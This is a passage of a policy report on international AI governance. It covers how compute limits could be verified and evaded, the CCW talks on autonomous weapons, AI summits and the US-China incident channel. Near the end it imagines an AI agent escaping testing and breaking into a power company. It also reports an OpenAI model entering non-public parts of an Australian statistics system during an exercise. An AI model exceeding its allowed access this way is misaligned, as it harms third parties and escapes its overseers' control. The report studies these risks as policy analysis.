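| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | Good, unless the owner hides it |
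| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Poor |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Almost none |

These estimates rest on little evidence. In the satellite study behind the 10-megawatt threshold, a computer program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers, but a government might manage to hide 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, for example inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Satellites do have the advantage of needing no permission and revealing little beyond a building's exterior.

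Power use can also show what a known chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia chip and made 930 five-second recordings. The chip was training or running one of 17 AI models, or doing one of 25 other activities, such as sitting idle. A program using only these recordings could tell training, running and non-AI activity apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in the data used to build it. Training stood out mainly because of the step in which the computer updates the model.

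They then tried to disguise training as ordinary use. A detector prepared for disguises caught most attempts, and the disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%. The slowdown is promising for inspectors, because a cheat who trains more slowly is exposed for longer. But the experiment used only one chip. At an error rate of 3%, a monitor would mislabel 3,000 chips each time it checked 100,000, although repeated readings might correct many of these errors. Inspectors would also need their own probe, since an operator could forge the readings from a chip's built-in sensors.

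Another check relies on the connections between chips. Training across many chips requires them to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart therefore favour dividing chips into groups, perhaps of 128, with connections between groups too slow for a large training run. This would probably require only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would never need to see the operator's code. However, slow connections would not prevent training small enough to fit within one group, or stop a model from becoming more capable by thinking for longer when it answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record everything entering or leaving a cluster for later checks. The design is still schematic, and the recorded traffic would be highly sensitive.

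### Hardware that reports what it computes

Ideally, a chip would prove that it had obeyed the rules without revealing anything else. In a proof-of-training system, the developer regularly saves the model's state during training and records the data used. A verifier can then repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the model came from the declared process. Another proposal is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could count operations or compare the chip's memory with the work its owner declared.

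These systems could catch an operator who lies about a known chip, and they would expose the fewest secrets if they worked. But they provide no information about chips that lack them, and a government that physically possesses a chip has years to look for a way around its protections. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version of the secure processor could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed proof of training as needing research and development, and it cited a judgement that using hardware to enforce rules remotely was "highly speculative".

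If countries agree to test each other's models, some Nvidia chips could be used to show that the model a country submits is the one it actually uses. These chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the chip's owner can't read. The check would work only if the seal holds against a foreign intelligence agency.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

People can report things that sensors would miss, such as an order to hide a project or a new method that needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But researchers need far more chips to test whether an idea still works at full scale, so monitors have another chance to notice it.

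Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors could interview many of them. Auditors could also be stationed inside the leading companies, as American regulators are at nuclear power plants. Whistleblowers could receive money or asylum for their families. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

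Governments could start interviewing scientists and rewarding whistleblowers now. A small, loyal team could still keep a secret, especially in a country that imprisons informants' relatives. Scientists may also give away far more secrets in an interview than a sensor would, and governments may see rewards for whistleblowers as payments for treason. These methods will become less effective as AI systems take over research, because projects will employ fewer people who could inform on them.

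### How speed helps a cheat

Suppose all these methods together have a 20% chance of catching a violation in any month. A secret project then has an 80% chance of going undetected each month. Its chance of going undetected for six months is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. For a three-month project, the chance is 0.8³, or about 51%.

Faster AI progress makes projects shorter. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. A hidden cluster that needed six months to train a forbidden model would need only two months a year later, and its chance of escaping detection would rise to 64%. The cheater could instead take the full six months with a third of the chips, in a building that is harder to find. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 H100s today would need only 1,000 in about two years, moving it from the first row of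 the table above to the second. In a little over four years, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need 10²², and the draft treaty requires no approval below that level.

A fixed monitoring system therefore becomes less effective over time, even if nobody finds a new way to evade it. The draft treaty lets officials lower the thresholds, and its ban on research is meant to slow the decline. But lower thresholds bring more buildings and people under inspection, and the research ban is one of the hardest parts of the treaty to check.

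Detection also has to come early enough for other countries to act. If they need two months to respond, they have to discover a six-month project in its first four months and a three-month project in its first month. The six-month project has a 41% chance of escaping detection for that long, and the three-month project has an 80% chance. Daley makes the same point about a regime that discovers a forbidden model only after someone has trained and copied it.

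Monitors could compensate by raising the monthly chance of detection from 20% to 36%, which would reduce the three-month project's chance of escaping detection to 26%. Adding a second method as good as the first would achieve this only if the two were independent. Satellite images and electricity records both reveal sites through signs of high power use, so a site hidden from one may be hidden from the other.

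The calculation is also too optimistic because it applies the same 20% chance of discovery every month. If half of all secret sites have a 40% chance of discovery each month and the other half are too well hidden ever to be found, the average chance in the first month is still 20%, but 52% of sites would remain hidden after six months. A monitor who has found nothing for half a year should therefore be only partly reassured.

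### Missing tools or missing will?

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that the world lacks "the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build these tools. Most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart reviewed needed years of research. A government that refuses to sign an agreement nobody can check may be acting prudently.

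Scher and Thiergart think checking would probably be feasible even if governments needed it very soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. If both governments decided tomorrow that they had to stop, inspectors could begin counting chips and switching off data centres with the equipment they have. But a leader who expected to win the race and stay ahead would refuse a limit even if perfect monitoring hardware existed.

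Recent diplomacy gives some support to the view that a lack of political will is the main problem, since even steps that need little or no inspection have been modest. In September 2026 the United States offered China a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China had not yet said whether it would accept. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November the two presidents agreed that people should control major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work. But leaders may choose vague promises because they know that nobody could check precise ones.

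Coe and Vaynman would object to separating the two explanations. A government may refuse inspectors because of what they would see, and outsiders then blame a lack of political will. Better technology could increase the will to agree by reducing what inspectors have to see. But governments would still have to decide how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements, and that opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that it couldn't be verified.

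A lack of political will is the more immediate obstacle to limiting the largest training runs, because these runs need sites big enough that existing methods have a good chance of finding them. For limits on small clusters or on research, states also lack the tools to check compliance, and each year of progress makes more of the dangerous work possible in these harder-to-check settings.

Scher and colleagues suggest how governments might build trust and tools together, in six stages that they present as one possible path:

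1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems, and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
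5. Countries use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. They build it once they have solved those problems.

The early stages require little of either side and expose few secrets. Some of the technical work could start before any treaty. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has American and Chinese co-authors, calls for research and testing that both countries can trust. Daley cites an encouraging precedent, a group of scientists who developed and tested ways to detect nuclear explosions before governments had agreed on a complete ban, but their work took two decades. If AI training continued to become three times more efficient each year, a monitoring system that took only four years to develop would have to find projects about 80 times smaller than those it was designed to find.

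## Why have talks on military AI produced so little?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for longer than any other military use of AI, so these weapons are the best case for studying what happens once talks begin. An autonomous weapon can find, choose and attack a target without further human action. One example is a drone that searches an area by itself and dives at whatever its software classifies as a tank. The term excludes drones that a pilot steers by video. After 13 years, the talks have produced an agreed description of these weapons, a list of non-binding measures and an instruction to draft something by the end of 2028.

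### Thirteen years in Geneva

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, an independent expert reporting to the UN Human Rights Council, urged countries to pause the development of autonomous weapons. That November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss them. The CCW is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons through separate protocols for each kind, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel.

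The parties held three meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, the first of which is that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons. In 2023 the parties asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant writing parts of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

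The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it at a meeting the following week (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript). The report is not binding. It describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirms that the laws of war apply, calls for control and human judgment, and lists ways to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

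The parties then met from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they agreed in the early hours of 21 November to have the expert group spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument. The parties will decide only after that whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

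### What governments wanted

Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It said that existing law already covers weapons that use AI and that these weapons could reduce the harm of war. It agreed that people must keep control but wanted each state to decide how. It hoped that the expert group would continue as a forum for discussion.

The United States was more positive about the report and did not rule out an instrument. It asked for a mandate of several years with more sessions, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how each country applies the law. Each request is reasonable on its own, but together they would have delayed any decision on new duties. JURIST reported that in November the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions.

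In a very short statement, China supported developing rules for new technologies within the CCW and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate", without committing to anything specific.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a treaty. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not settle what three years of talks had left open, and wanted a protocol to "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". Panama doubted that further meetings were worth the money without a mandate to negotiate, and suggested limiting them to five days if the old mandate continued.

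Singapore shares this campaign's hope for binding rules but pointed out its main difficulty, which is that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use these weapons stayed out. Supporters can reply that waiting for those states to join lets them control the timetable.

### The consensus rule

The CCW takes decisions by consensus, which in practice lets any one party block them. Magnus Løvold, a writer on disarmament who supports a treaty, traced how this rule affected a single sentence. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), Løvold reported that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had circulated a draft mandate on 23 October. The later versions below come from Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

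| Date in 2026 | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate, and complete a draft protocol by 2028 |
| 19 November, evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| 21 November, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
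| 21 November, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A clear majority had backed the October proposal early in the conference week. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind, and it objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's opponents therefore spent Friday night making concessions.

Under a consensus rule, the state that minds failure least has the most bargaining power. If the November conference had ended without agreement, the treaty's supporters would have lost their expert group and much of their momentum. Russia would have kept the existing law, which it considers sufficient. It also wanted the group to survive, so it had something to lose, but evidently less than Austria or Mexico did.

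States can also use the veto on procedural matters. On 12 and 13 November, two annual CCW meetings on mines and other explosives ended without adopting their agendas (Løvold, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, 2026). Russia had demanded limits on when observer organisations could speak, because the European Union uses its observer's slot to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The United States objected to the Russian conditions. On 16 November, Russia also blocked the agenda of the main conference (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). This dispute over Ukraine took time from the five days the conference had to discuss autonomous weapons.

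Majority voting would not have produced adequate rules either, because a majority could have adopted a treaty but could not have made Russia or the United States join it. The consensus rule replaced one kind of failure described earlier, a sound agreement that key states stay out of, with another, an agreement that requires almost nothing. Which is worse depends on whether a treaty can influence countries outside it. Supporters of a treaty without the key states think it can, and point to the landmine and cluster-munition treaties that states made outside the CCW.

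### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

A definition determines which weapons a rule would affect, so states have good reason to argue over it. A broad definition might cover the automatic guns that navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles, while a very narrow one might cover nothing that any army wants.

In April 2018 China submitted a position paper that listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. It would have to be lethal, act without human control through its whole task, be impossible to switch off once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few commanders would want a weapon they couldn't stop, and indiscriminate weapons are already illegal. A country could therefore support a ban on weapons that meet this definition and give up almost nothing.

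By December 2025 the experts had moved to a much broader draft. The version in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons combined with other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The group agreed on the final version in September 2026. The United States called this one of the group's two main advances and said agreement had been difficult partly because the technology was changing so fast. Some ambiguity evidently remains, since Colombia wanted future work to take account of the chair's statements on how to interpret the text.

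Delegations then argued over what the rules should require. Early in 2026, some participants complained that a draft had dropped agreed language on predictability, reliability and traceability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The September report also omitted this language. A commander must be able to predict what a weapon will do to judge whether an attack is lawful. Austria said that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute. Brazil regretted that the report did not recognise an existing ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit.

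The long dispute over definitions probably reflected disagreement about whether to have new rules at all, though defining the terms was also technically difficult. If definitions had been the main obstacle, progress should have become easier after September, but eleven weeks later Russia would not accept the word "negotiate".

### Choosing the forum

A state that likes the present situation will prefer a forum where it has a veto. Russia told the September meeting that discussing autonomous weapons anywhere but the CCW would be counterproductive, and India warned against "parallel mandates". Countries that want new rules have turned to the UN General Assembly, where every member has a vote and none can block a resolution. In May 2025 the Assembly held informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. The United States, China and Pakistan spoke at them, according to Reaching Critical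 Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

Some states defend the CCW for reasons other than blocking a treaty. South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate but opposed moving the talks because it feared that several competing processes would deepen the divisions. South Korea stressed keeping all the major powers involved. A treaty written elsewhere might attract few of the countries building the weapons.

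The possibility of leaving gives the majority some leverage, since Russia values a forum it can control. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which allows a majority of the parties to call a conference on a new protocol, though that conference might still need consensus to adopt anything. Two days before the review conference opened, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, Grete Herlofson, urged Norway to prepare a parallel process outside the CCW. But the majority accepted a weak text in November instead of walking out, perhaps because it was unsure how many countries would follow.

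### Slow diplomacy

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026. The expert group was also supposed to finish early, "preferably before the end of 2025" according to its chair's briefing (Permanent Representation of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*), but it took until September 2026. In three years it held 30 days of formal meetings, plus informal consultations. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*), and delegates skipped the general debate.

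The cost of running a fixed AI task fell about 64-fold during the group's three-year mandate, at the yearly rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate. The use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, has meanwhile grown in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere, according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026).

Even a protocol adopted in 2028 would take time to enter into force. The CCW's latest protocol, on explosives left behind after wars, was adopted in 2003 and entered into force in 2006. If states adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons at the end of 2028 and it took equally long, it would apply from late 2031, 18 years after the parties first agreed to discuss such weapons.

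Slow talks matter less if the rules are general enough. A duty to keep a person in charge of decisions to kill still applies when a new model comes out, and the chair said the group had written its description of the weapons to last. Governments also decide how often to meet, and the United States itself asked for more sessions. The delay has contributed to the poor results, but it also partly reflects how little some governments want the talks to succeed.

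### Agreements without a veto

Several other agreements on military AI do not require consensus, because each state can choose whether to endorse them. They offer a rough test of how much the consensus rule explains the lack of progress.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action". The Dutch had not invited Russia. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", which called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text, "Pathways to Action". Neither the United States nor China signed it.

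All three texts were voluntary, so fear of binding obligations can't fully explain the decline. More specific language probably put some countries off. The new American administration that took office in 2025 was also more averse to international commitments on AI. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments in A Coruña as caught in a prisoner's dilemma.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including the United States but not Russia or China. They promise, among other things, to review new weapons for legality, test them, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each state checks its own compliance. The first draft also included a commitment to human control over decisions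 to use nuclear weapons, but the version other states endorsed in November 2023 left this out.

### Votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
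| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The vote totals barely changed, but the resolutions became more demanding. The first mainly requested a report from the Secretary-General. The 2025 resolution, as quoted by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025), called for the experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiation". The 2026 version called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". About 160 states kept voting yes as the demands grew, which is decent evidence that a norm is strengthening. India also stopped voting no. But the United States started voting no, and it matters much more to the outcome than most of the 163.

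The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because "an instrument" could be voluntary. At the review conference three weeks later, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules, according to JURIST.

The Assembly has also looked beyond autonomous weapons. In November 2024 its First Committee approved a Dutch and South Korean resolution on AI in the military domain by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea voting against. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked for states' views, and it was easy to agree on partly because it required so little.

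### Human control of nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The United States and China have made a similar statement. This is the clearest limit on military AI that any nuclear powers have accepted, and they gave up little by accepting it, because national leaders are unlikely to want a machine to start a nuclear war.

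Countries have found it harder to agree on a wider rule. In 2025 the First Committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution asking all nuclear-armed states to affirm human control over AI in their nuclear command systems. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, although three of them had already promised something very close to it. Governments may resist having other countries write a limit that they would accept in their own words.

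The promise also doesn't rule out the dangers described earlier, because a president could keep formal control while relying on AI for the warning and the recommended response. Outsiders can't see how much those systems influence the decision.

### How the instruments score

The table applies the four conditions for adequate rules, judging each instrument against the danger it addresses.

| Instrument | Coverage | Membership | Compliance | Timing |
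|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW decision of 2026 | Unknown until states draft the text | Good: 128 parties, including the main military powers | None yet | Poor: draft due in 2028, weapons already in use |
| REAIM texts | Broad but vague | Poor: no United States or China in 2026 | None | Good |
| Political Declaration | Fair: testing, training and switching off | Fair: 58 states, without Russia or China | Each state checks itself | Good |
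| General Assembly resolutions | Poor: mostly requests for talks and reports | Fair: very wide support, but Russia and the United States oppose the main one | None | Fair |
| US, British and French nuclear statement | Narrow but clear | Poor: three of nine nuclear-armed states | None that outsiders can see | Good |

None of the instruments ensures compliance, partly because verification is hard. An army could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous with a software update, and an inspector examining the drone might not notice the change. But states have not set up even modest checks, such as a duty to report how they reviewed a new weapon. The American proposal for exchanges about review practices would be a small start, though it is voluntary.

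The consensus rule deserves only part of the blame. The REAIM summits and the Political Declaration gave no country a veto and imposed no legal duties, yet they still failed to win lasting support from all three leading military powers. A better procedure would let willing countries move faster, but it wouldn't get the others to agree.

### Reasons to be less pessimistic

One defence of the lack of new rules is that the laws of war already apply, as they did to the Minab strike. Russia relies on this argument, and it has some force, because an autonomous weapon that can't tell civilians from fighters in a given place is already illegal to use there.

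Most governments at the review conference replied that those laws were not written with automated targeting in mind. The disagreement is about who makes the legal judgment. When software chooses the target, a commander may have approved the attack hours earlier without knowing what the weapon would find. The law requires precautions but doesn't specify how predictable the weapon must be, or how long it may search unsupervised. If states agreed on these points, they should have found it easy to write them down, so the fight over a few words about predictability suggests that they don't agree, or that some governments value the ambiguity.

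Soft norms can also harden over time, and the CCW offers some evidence of this. According to India, the measures agreed in 2026 "build upon and concretize" the 11 principles of 2019. Officials who write national policies and train soldiers now have a common vocabulary. But norms can also weaken. The Political Declaration no longer has its sentence on nuclear weapons, REAIM lost its two most important signatories, and the experts' report became weaker in its final week. The actors whose acceptance matters most in CIGI's account have been moving away from these norms.

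The Swiss foreign ministry called the November decision "a significant step forward", in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). But the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role in guarding the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate (ICRC, 2026).

The new mandate is a real advance on the 2023 one because it calls for an instrument, rather than just "elements of an instrument", and sets a date. However, both mandates require consensus and leave the legal status open, so the governments that removed the word "negotiate" can also block a binding protocol in 2028.

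## What have governments agreed about advanced AI?

Outside the military field, governments have addressed AI at a series of summits, at the United Nations, in a European human rights treaty and in direct talks between the United States and China. By December 2026, none of these efforts had limited how capable the AI systems built by countries or companies may be. The most promising result was an agreement between the United States and China to warn each other about AI incidents, although they had not said publicly which incidents would count.

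### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries that signed its declaration, including the United States and China, said that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together, which led to the International AI Safety Report. Britain and the United States also each set up a government institute to test models. Three more summits followed.

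| Summit | Who signed the main text | Who stayed out | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No leading AI power | Severe risks from frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | United States, Britain | Access, sustainability, investment |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | No leading AI power | Access, development, growth |

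In Seoul, the governments said they would jointly define the point at which a model's risks become severe. They meant to make progress on this before Paris, but the Paris statement did not define it. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu of China, made a more concrete promise in Seoul to publish safety policies and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit that each company set for itself.

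The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris for nearly opposite reasons. The British government complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and said too little about national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, gave a speech warning against excessive regulation. President Emmanuel Macron promoted €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Chesterman reports that many attendees thought the event was more of a trade show than a forum on managing AI. Britain and the United States also removed "safety" from the names of their testing institutes in 2025.

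The New Delhi declaration regained the support of the United States and the United Kingdom, but it was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". The United States could still endorse the declaration because the text required almost nothing.

Many countries had good reasons to want a different agenda from Bletchley's. In 2024 the UN counted seven leading international initiatives on AI governance. Chesterman notes that only the G7 countries, a group of rich democracies, belonged to all seven, while a hundred other countries belonged to none. A government whose citizens barely have access to AI may reasonably care more about access than about superintelligence. The wider agenda attracted more signatures but added no commitments on the dangers that worried the governments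 at Bletchley.

### A scientific panel and a human rights treaty

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and write an annual summary of the evidence on AI. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other groups. Its first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. The panel is not allowed to recommend policies, and neither body covers military AI.

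When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel could still be useful if it narrowed governments' uncertainty about where the danger begins, an uncertainty that mattered a great deal in the experiments on climate thresholds. But it would have to persuade the American government.

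The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain, the EU and Israel were among the first to sign. China has no part in it. The treaty takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. More than a dozen states signed in the first year, but none ratified.

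The treaty would do little for national security even if fully ratified. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for instance when an official uses AI to decide who gets a benefit. National defence is outside its scope, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. They also have wide freedom in how they deal with private companies. Governments were willing to make binding promises about AI partly because they left out the uses they consider most sensitive.

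### The United States and China

The American and Chinese governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), this was partly because the Americans wanted to discuss technical questions while the Chinese preferred a broader conversation.

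President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. Fudan University (2026) sees the visit as a move towards more practical talks on AI. Four days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two countries' leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

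American officials hoped for at least one round of talks on AI alone before Xi's return visit in September. Their priority was a joint working group of officials with technical knowledge and the authority to negotiate. After many delays, AI became one item in trade negotiations between US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

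The mood worsened before Xi arrived. On 8 September, the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese developers of systematically extracting data from American models to train their own, a practice known as distillation. They said the Chinese government probably knew. China's commerce ministry called distillation normal in the industry and threatened to retaliate if Washington punished Chinese companies. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, expected little more than a statement of principles and thought concrete joint steps might need "some accident or crisis".

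At the Washington summit, which ended on 25 September, the United States and China set up a regular AI dialogue, with the next round due in November, and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments", and Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is". Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that Trump named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail, which would leave AI safeguards to domestic law enforcement.

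Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). They still reached an understanding on military AI, and the fullest public account of it comes from Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

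Bessent first said the understanding was that people should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, which would cover a drone choosing a single target. He then said that no "major military operation" should start without a person, a narrower rule that probably would not cover the drone. Even the narrower rule goes beyond the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. Two days later in Geneva, the talks on autonomous weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate, so the leaders' understanding evidently did not settle the issue for their diplomats.

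BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader deal in Shenzhen on guardrails for AI safety. In his remarks, Bessent mentioned no deal beyond military use, so it is safer to assume there was no broader deal.

### What the incident channel could do

By the end of September, China had accepted the American proposal for incident alerts, at least in principle. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments announcing, in almost the same words, that the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese government wrote "AI". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, so the American wording probably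 doesn't limit the channel to systems far beyond human ability.

The channel was still under development in mid-November. The governments also planned to share good practice on testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Neither government had said who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

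Suppose an AI agent being tested by a Chinese company escapes and gets into the computers of an American power company. The Americans see an intrusion from China into critical infrastructure. An early call from Beijing explaining that this was an accident might stop them from treating it as an attack. However, a government that had launched a real attack would also want to call it an accident. To be believed, Chinese officials would have to offer something an attacker wouldn't give away, such as the agent's activity records or a way to shut it down. Governments would therefore have to agree in advance what an alert must contain, and accept that some alerts will reveal secrets about how a company's models work.

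A government also cannot pass on information it doesn't have. Google's intrusions of May 2026, for example, became public only in September. A law requiring developers to report promptly to their own government would make the international channel more useful, because without one an alert could arrive months late or not at all.

The notification channel between the United States and China excludes other countries. OpenAI disclosed that, during an exercise in June, one of its models entered non-public parts of a system for Australian health insurance statistics. The company found no sign that the model had reached any patient's records. Under a bilateral arrangement, the American government would have no duty to tell Australia about the incident. A wider agreement could build on the American and Chinese one, but only after the two countries had made theirs work.

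Despite these gaps, the channel addresses a real danger, and it is one of the easier agreements to keep because the two sides give up very little by agreeing to talk. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. An official who has never spoken to their counterpart will find it harder to judge whether a warning is sincere.

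### Rival clubs

Each country has also been gathering its own partners. In November 2026, the United States and eight other governments agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply chains exposed to risks involving China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) cites the *Financial Times* for the number of governments. This minilateral agreement may well be effective, because a few countries make most of the equipment and parts needed for advanced chips. But its purpose is to protect its members' technology from a rival, and it does not commit them to building AI more safely.

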